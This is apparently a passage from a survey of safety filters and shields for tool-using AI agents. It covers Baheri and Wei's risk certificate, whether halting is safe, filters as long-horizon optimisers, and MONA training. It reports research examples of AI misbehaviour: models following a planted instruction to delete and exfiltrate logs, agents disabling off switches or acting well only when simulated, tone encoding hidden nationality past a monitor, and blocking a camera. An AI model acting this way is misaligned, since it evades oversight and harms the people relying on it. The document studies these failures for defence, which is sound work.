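*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) comes closest to giving a tool-using agent the kind of guarantee that a robot's filter has. The paper's shield sits between an agent and its tools. It replaces the agent's transcript with a few true-or-false statements, as ProbGuard does, and lists the types of tool call permitted for each combination of them. Halting is always permitted and hands control to a human.

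The certificate rests on four assumptions:

- The listed facts and the next action are enough to determine the probabilities of what happens next. The rest of the transcript adds nothing.
- Harm is permanent, so an agent that has reached an unsafe state stays there.
- Halting always leads to a safe state, unless the harm has already happened.
- The result of an action doesn't depend on which agent took it.

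An engineer must also list every result that each action could have, though not how likely each result is.

Let H_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within k steps from state s, given the worst agent that obeys the shield. H₀ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. For the other states, apart from the halted one, where the risk is always 0:

H_k(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) H_{k−1}(s′)

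This is close to the equation that ACAS X uses to choose an advisory. ACAS X takes a minimum over actions because it chooses the action itself, whereas the shield takes a maximum because the agent chooses and might be hostile. The agent can base its choice on its whole transcript, since the first assumption restricts only how the environment responds.

The true probabilities P are unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from an agent's ordinary logs. For each pair of state and action, they fix a number of samples before looking at the data and use exactly that many, because letting the number depend on the results would invalidate the statistics. If a pair has too few samples, the calculation allows any probabilities for the listed results.

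The remaining estimates could still be wrong, so the calculation surrounds each one with a *confidence set* of probabilities that the data can't rule out. The set's radius is:

r = √( (2/n) × ln( (2^m − 2) × R / δ ) )

Here n is the number of samples for the pair, m is the number of possible results, R is the number of pairs with more than one possible result, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one of the sets doesn't contain the true probabilities. The radius limits the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities across all results.

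*Robust value iteration* then repeats the equation for H_k with the most dangerous probabilities in each confidence set, which it finds by shifting up to r/2 of the probability from the safest results to the most harmful ones. The final number is the certificate. With probability at least 1 − δ, no agent that obeys the shield has a higher chance than this of causing harm within the stated number of steps.

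Software builds the shield by first permitting every action, then removing one at a time until the certificate meets the engineer's risk limit. This always succeeds because a shield that permits only halting has zero risk.

### How much data does the certificate need?

Suppose there are 50 pairs with two possible results each, 1,000 samples per pair and an accepted error of 5%. Then (2² − 2) × 50 / 0.05 is 2,000, whose natural logarithm is about 7.6, and the radius is:

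r = √( 0.002 × 7.6 ) ≈ 0.12

When an action has two possible results, each probability could be wrong by half of this, or about 6 percentage points. The certificate therefore does not rule out a 6% chance of harm from an action that caused none in 1,000 samples.

These errors add up over a task. In general, the certificate can exceed the true worst-case risk by at most the number of steps times the radius. For ten steps this limit is about 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. A direct calculation gives a more useful ten-step bound of about 47% if every step carries a possible 6% risk that never appeared in the logs. Reducing that bound to 5% would take about 145,000 samples for each pair.

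Part of the problem is that this formula is loose for rare events. With the same 1,000 samples, the simpler formula for trials without a failure, described earlier for learned robot filters, would give an upper bound of about 0.7% on the risk per step. The ten-step bound would then be about 7%.

An engineer's knowledge of what each tool can do helps even more than a sharper formula. If reading a file can't delete anything, harm isn't on the list of possible results, and the confidence set adds no immediate risk. The shield can then forbid only the few actions that might cause harm. The certificate therefore depends heavily on these lists, and a missing entry invalidates it.

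Baheri and Wei checked their method on a small grid where they could calculate the true risk. A shield built from 12,000 runs had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. They repeated the test 100 times at each of two sample sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk. But the shield forbade about half of the available moves.

### Seven agents behind one shield

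A second test used a simulated file system. An agent had to get confirmation and then change a file in a protected directory. It had tools to read, write and delete files, send data, and change permissions. It could do harm if it changed permissions before getting confirmation and then wrote or deleted files, or if it deleted something elsewhere and then sent data out.

The researchers built the shield from 4,000 runs of a well-behaved scripted agent that never did either. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified zero risk, because the logs contained no harm, and a hostile agent then caused harm every time. The robust shield, which treated untried actions as potentially dangerous, stopped the hostile agent while forbidding only 4.2% of the combinations of state and action.

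They then ran the scripted agent and six versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, behind the same shield. In about 30% of runs, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When the shield blocked an action, the agent had to propose another, and the shield halted the run after four blocked actions in a row. The table shows four of the seven agents.

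| Agent | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, with shield | Succeeded, no shield | Succeeded, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The worst of the seven was unsafe in 84.7% of its runs without the shield, but none was unsafe in any of the 1,050 runs with it. From those runs alone, we can be 95% confident that the average failure rate with the shield is at most about 0.3%.

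The results for the 7-billion-parameter model show how precise the shield can be. This model caused harm only when attacked, and without the shield, 31 of the 39 attacks on it succeeded. When the shield was on, it blocked only the 39 deletions that the attacker had asked for, and the model completed as many tasks as before.

These runs are the best evidence so far that one filter can protect against several different agents. But the certified risk in this file system was already zero, so they mainly confirm that the software matches the proof. Baheri and Wei also designed the file system themselves, and it was simple enough to describe with four facts.

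They tested whether the listed facts were sufficient by checking whether earlier states helped to predict the next one. They found no such effect with the full list, but when they removed confirmation from the list, the test detected a problem in four of the seven cases it could check. This kind of test can expose a bad list of facts, but it can't prove that a list is complete. If the omitted history could change the probabilities by a total of up to η, the certified risk rises by at most Tη/2 over T steps. For ten steps and η = 0.02, that adds up to 10 percentage points.

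### Is halting always safe?

The certificate assumes that an agent can always stop safely, but many jobs have stages where stopping does damage. For example, if the shield halts an agent after it pays a supplier's invoice but before it records the payment, an employee could find the invoice marked as unpaid and pay it again.

Ray proves that a filter checking actions before they happen can't guarantee that every payment is later confirmed. The filter can't take back a payment or make the agent confirm one, and blocking all payments would also stop agents that would have confirmed them. Preventing harm from an agent's failure to act therefore requires more than such a filter.

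Stopping an agent also doesn't stop everything it has started. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that no interruption can undo effects an agent has already had on outside systems. Under the EU's AI Act, a system should be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", and whether an agent has done so depends on which parts stopped and what they preserved. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, describes scheduled tasks that kept running past their limit and error messages for changes that had succeeded. It recommends separating completed actions from cancelled ones so that a person who takes over can tell what happened.

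Engineers can design tasks so that an agent can halt more safely. For example, the agent can edit a copy of a database and replace the original only when everything is finished, so stopping halfway leaves the original untouched. Another option is a fallback that cleans up before it stops. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes an earlier system that applies the logic of the drone's filter to tool calls. The system looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse a call, and rejects the call if it is too hard to reverse.

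*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs to halt the agent and, when necessary, reverse its effects. Changes to files and settings can be reversed, but an email that someone has already read can't be, so actions of that kind have to pass a check before they happen.

### Does the environment react to the agent?

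The other doubtful assumption is that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. This is true of deleting a file, but people respond differently to different agents. When agents ask a manager for approval, a more persuasive agent may get it for requests that the manager ought to refuse. An attacker may also write hidden instructions that work on one particular model. Baheri and Wei exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity.

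The assumption can fail even for ordinary software if the list of actions is too coarse. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 scripts that an old model ran without harm, all recorded as "run a script". A new model writes more complicated scripts, some of which delete data. The shield treats running any script as the same action, so it applies the old model's record to the new model's scripts. Dividing the action into safer and riskier kinds would help, but sorting scripts correctly requires predicting what they do.

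This weakens the certificate's main advantage, which is that a company can replace the model without repeating the analysis. Skipping the repeat analysis is reasonable for tools with a few well-understood effects, such as a form that transfers money between listed accounts. But for tools that run code or send free text, switching to a more capable model could make the old logs misleading.

### What the shield can't supply

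A shield can prevent harm without making an agent able to do its task. When the smallest Qwen model always picked its most probable answer, it began every run by trying to change permissions before it had confirmation. The shield blocked each attempt, but the model never completed the task, with or without the shield.

The 3-billion-parameter model also skipped the confirmation, but it went back for it after the shield refused the change, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. A shield that halted the run at the first refusal would have prevented this improvement. As with ProbGuard's warnings, a second attempt helped only because the agent could find a better action.

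ReGuard can take over from a weak driver and finish the drive because its developers trained it to reach the end of the track as well as to avoid crashes. Baheri and Wei's shield, by contrast, can only refuse an action or halt the run.

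## Is a short-sighted controller behind a filter itself a long-horizon optimiser?

A guard like ReGuard, which can finish a drive by itself, looks less like a check on an agent than like a second agent. The hope behind filters was to add foresight about harm to an agent that has no long-range goals. If the agent and filter together pursue such goals, that hope fails, however harmless each part looks alone. Three questions about the combined system are easy to confuse:

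- How far ahead does the task objective look?
- How far ahead does the constraint look?
- Does the whole system choose actions for their distant results?

A small example distinguishes a filtered short-sighted controller from a long-horizon optimiser. An agent can go left, go right or wait. Going left gives a reward of 3 now but makes a failure some steps later unavoidable. Going right gives 1 now and nothing later. Waiting gives 0 now and 10 later. Going right and waiting are both safe.

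| System | Task horizon | Constraint horizon | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy agent | One step | None | Left | 3, then failure |
| Greedy agent behind a filter | One step | Unlimited | Right | 1 |
| Long-range planner behind a filter | Unlimited | Unlimited | Wait | 10 |

The filtered greedy agent has foresight only about harm. It avoids a failure that may be a thousand steps away, but it would still go right if waiting earned a reward of 10 million.

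This is encouraging, because the usual worry about long-range agents is that they will gather money, access and influence for later use, and these are worth nothing to an agent that counts only its present reward. But the short-sightedness comes entirely from the task policy. A filter's guarantee holds for every task policy, so the task policy can be a long-range planner, and the filter will only remove "left" from its options. If "wait" stands for a year spent quietly gaining access to a company's accounts, and the failure set doesn't cover that, the filter will allow it.

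### The case for "yes"

The filter accounts for long-term consequences through an optimisation over unlimited time. The fallback in Hsu and colleagues' least-restrictive filter maximises the safety value, so the system is literally a long-range maximiser while the fallback is in control.

Even when the fallback is idle, the filter has to "conserve the option to use it at a later time", as Hsu and colleagues put it. People fear that a power-seeking agent would also keep its options open. Whether doing so is harmless in a filter depends on what could take the option away.

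Suppose an operator can cut a flying drone's motors by radio from up to a kilometre away, and the designer counts the operator's signal as a disturbance. In the worst case the operator sends it immediately and the drone falls, so no action can guarantee the safety of a drone flying within a kilometre. A drone further away is safe as long as it stays there, and the filter will block any action that would bring it into range. The drone avoids shutdown because the filter has a rule against crashing and a list of disturbances that includes the operator's signal, even though nobody gave the drone that goal.

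The designer can fix this by making the signal trigger a landing, so that shutdown ends in a safe state. Baheri and Wei's shield similarly always permits the agent to halt and treats the result as safe. The designer could also fix this by leaving the operator out of the list of disturbances, but then the guarantee wouldn't cover a crash that the operator causes.

Bajcsy and Fisac treat people as opponents in this mathematical sense, and call the worst-case human a "virtual adversary". This is usually harmless, since a car that allows for a pedestrian stepping into the road isn't hostile to pedestrians. But a person's attempt to correct the AI also counts as a disturbance in the analysis, unless the designers give it another role.

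Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that better models of how people respond to AI could help someone build manipulative systems. They reply that a safety analysis considers all plausible human responses without estimating how likely each one is, so its predictions are harder to exploit. That is a good answer for a strict worst-case analysis, because if a person might ignore any advice, no choice of words is guaranteed to help, just as no TCAS advisory helps a pilot who ignores them all.

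But a fallback that has to work through people needs some model of how they will respond. The adviser in *From Refusal to Recovery* dealt with a fixed simulated driver, not the worst possible one, and used urgent wording to persuade a driver who ignored calmer advice. This is weak evidence that filters learn to manipulate, because the researchers' prompt had mentioned the need for urgency. But it shows that a fallback can work by influencing a person, and a rule against crashing doesn't distinguish between informing the driver and frightening them.

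### The case for "no"

The filter switches based only on the sign of the safety value, so it allows an action that leaves the car a metre to spare as readily as one that leaves a kilometre. A company that maximises profit can always use more money, but the filter's objective is fully met once it has kept the car out of doomed states. Inside the safe set, the task policy makes all the choices. Bajcsy and Fisac keep the fallback as a last resort for this reason, and expect that an AI that always followed its safety policy would be too cautious to be useful.

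The fallback doesn't have to be a maximiser either. Isaacs's score is used to decide whether failure can be avoided, and any policy that avoids it would do. Auto GCAS always performs the same roll and pull-up rather than searching for the best escape, and it works well.

These points are convincing for a system like Auto GCAS, which rarely intervenes and has only one response when it does. They are weaker for a filter that is active most of the time. ReGuard's adviser intervened on 72% of steps with the stubborn driver, so much of the behaviour in those runs depended on the fallback.

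A limited goal can also require drastic actions. Suppose a filter must keep the chance of a data breach over the next ten years below 1%, and its fallback can change anyone's permissions. Locking out every employee might be the surest way to meet the target. The fallback has far too much power, even though its goal is modest. For an AI agent, restricting the fallback's actions probably matters more than restricting its goal.

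### A test for agency

This dispute is partly about words, because any behaviour maximises some score, such as one that is 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for everything else. The filtered greedy agent is also equivalent to an ordinary greedy agent whose immediate reward for going left is minus infinity. The system can therefore be described either as looking only one step ahead or as going right to avoid a distant failure. Both descriptions predict the same choice, so observing that choice can't settle the dispute.

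*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A mouse that goes right because the cheese is usually there would learn to go left if the cheese moved, so it is an agent.

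The test also distinguishes ends from means. The mouse is on ice and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it slipped more than half the time, it would do better to set off in the opposite direction. But it would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so the cheese is an end and being in the right place is only a means to it.

Whether a filter counts as an agent depends on what the analyst includes in the system. A filter with a stored braking formula will keep using it after the brakes wear out, so the filter by itself isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat whose heater has started to cool the room, and of a trained policy that has stopped learning. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together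 count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

Some filters adapt without an engineer, such as Fisac and colleagues' drone filter, which re-estimated the disturbances during flight. A fallback built from a language model might also adapt, without further training, by changing its plan when someone tells it that an action now has a different effect.

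We can now apply the test to the filtered greedy agent together with the process that computes its filter. The agent would go left if that no longer led to failure, but its choice would stay the same if waiting brought a larger reward later. The combined system therefore chooses actions for their distant results only when those results are failures, so it seems to be a long-horizon optimiser only in that limited sense.

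The drone that stays out of radio range also looks less alarming under this test. If the operator's signal made it land safely, the filter would no longer need to keep it out of range. Avoiding shutdown is only a means to an end, so the designer can remove the need for it by changing what shutdown does. An agent that valued staying switched on for its own sake would be much harder to correct.

Checking each component separately isn't enough, as Kenton and colleagues show with a common learning design. An *actor* picks whichever action a *critic* rates highest, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Together they steer towards reward, so a diagram that treats the critic as the only agent wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

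The Scientist AI guardrail has a similar structure. Its predictor may have no preferences about the world, but the predictor and the rule that blocks risky actions together steer away from harm, as the designers intend. A proof about the predictor alone therefore can't establish what the whole system will pursue.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their classification depends on which variables the analyst includes in the model, so two careful analysts could disagree about where the agent is. For a safety analysis, it makes sense to include all the components that will run together and the training that produced them.

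### Which designs select most for distant results?

Filters differ in how much of the system's behaviour they choose for its long-term effects. The table runs from least to most.

| Design | Response to an unsafe proposal | What distant results can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Refuse it | Which actions are available |
| Switch to a fixed fallback | Carry out a preset manoeuvre | Also when the manoeuvre starts |
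| Nearest safe action | Change the proposal as little as possible | Also the size and direction of the correction |
| Switch to an optimised fallback | Take the action with the highest safety value | Every action while the fallback is in control |
| Filter-aware planner | Plan ahead so that the filter rarely has to act | Also the route taken before any override |
| Policy trained behind the filter | Learn from the overrides | Potentially everything the policy does |

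Switching to a fallback appears twice because its place depends on the type of fallback. A preset manoeuvre leaves almost no choice of action. An optimised fallback ignores the task and moves the system as far from failure as it can, whereas the nearest safe action stays close to what the short-sighted task policy proposed. For an AI agent, a refusal or a preset clean-up routine is therefore the better choice wherever it is safe. An optimised fallback that can send messages and change permissions needs much more scrutiny.

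A filter-aware planner has a reason to look ahead, if only to avoid being overridden. A car with such a planner swerves early and gently, but an agent that can affect its own monitor could instead find a way to avoid detection.

A policy trained behind a filter can be indifferent to the filter or learn to evade it, and Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the outcome depends on what the learning algorithm optimises. In one grid world, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Their version of Q-learning, which learned from the actions the agent actually carried out, did not disable the switch. An algorithm that searched directly for the policy with the highest total reward learned to disable it.

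In another test, the supervisor simulated the agent's policy before the real task and stopped the agent if the simulated policy exploited a flaw in the reward. The algorithm that maximised total reward learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task.

Indifference to interference also has a drawback. In a third environment, the agent could drink whisky that made many of its later moves random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored anything that would alter their later actions. These are toy problems, but they show that agents subject to the same override can learn either to ignore it or to work around it. An agent that has learned to work around its filter over many steps is no longer the short-sighted controller that the original proposal assumed.

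### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way to train an agent that stays short-sighted but can still follow long plans. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits it only with:

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

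The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. In the three-action example, an overseer might give left −100, right 0 and waiting +10. The totals are then −97, 1 and 10, so the agent learns to wait even though it is trained only on the current step. A filter is like a very crude form of approval that gives minus infinity to doomed actions and zero to all others. MONA's graded approval can account for future gains as well as future harms.

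A MONA agent learns a long plan only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA training gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making the action look better than it is.

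They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods:

- **Writing tests.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on tests that the researchers had held back.
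- **Judging loans.** A model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the monitor didn't notice. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.
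- **Blocking a camera.** In a grid world, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as the researchers intended.

When the researchers added noise to the approval in the camera setting, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but longer horizons made the camera trick more likely. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the trick.

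MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a frozen decision model's result for each rewritten application. The agent still optimised only one step, but it learned to slant its tone so that the frozen model would use nationality, and the cheating returned. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than on what happens when someone carries it out.

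Filters usually do the opposite of MONA. ReGuard, for example, learned its fallback from the simulated results of many steps, so its training is much closer to ordinary reinforcement learning than to MONA. Such a fallback can find escapes nobody anticipated, which helps when it is steering around an obstacle but is a risk when its actions are messages to people.

Using a more powerful predictor as the overseer can cause a similar problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market setting the approval in the loan task. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the cheating without understanding it. A predictor like the Scientist AI could cause the same failure if someone asked it only whether an action would score well.

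The two methods could still complement each other. Training a task policy with MONA would give it no incentive to prepare a way around its filter several steps in advance, and the filter could block harmful actions that the overseer had approved by mistake. But MONA doesn't prevent one-step tricks, such as writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. It also doesn't remove goals that a model picked up elsewhere in training.

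The steps have to be small enough for the overseer to judge. A script that runs overnight counts as one action, but it could contain an entire plan. MONA also reduces performance, because an overseer won't approve a good move that looks like a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant.

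In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems, because the risks were still limited. That reason looks weaker after the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, in which an agent created false identities to get malicious code into a real software project. An overseer who understood the exercise would have had no reason to approve the first false account.
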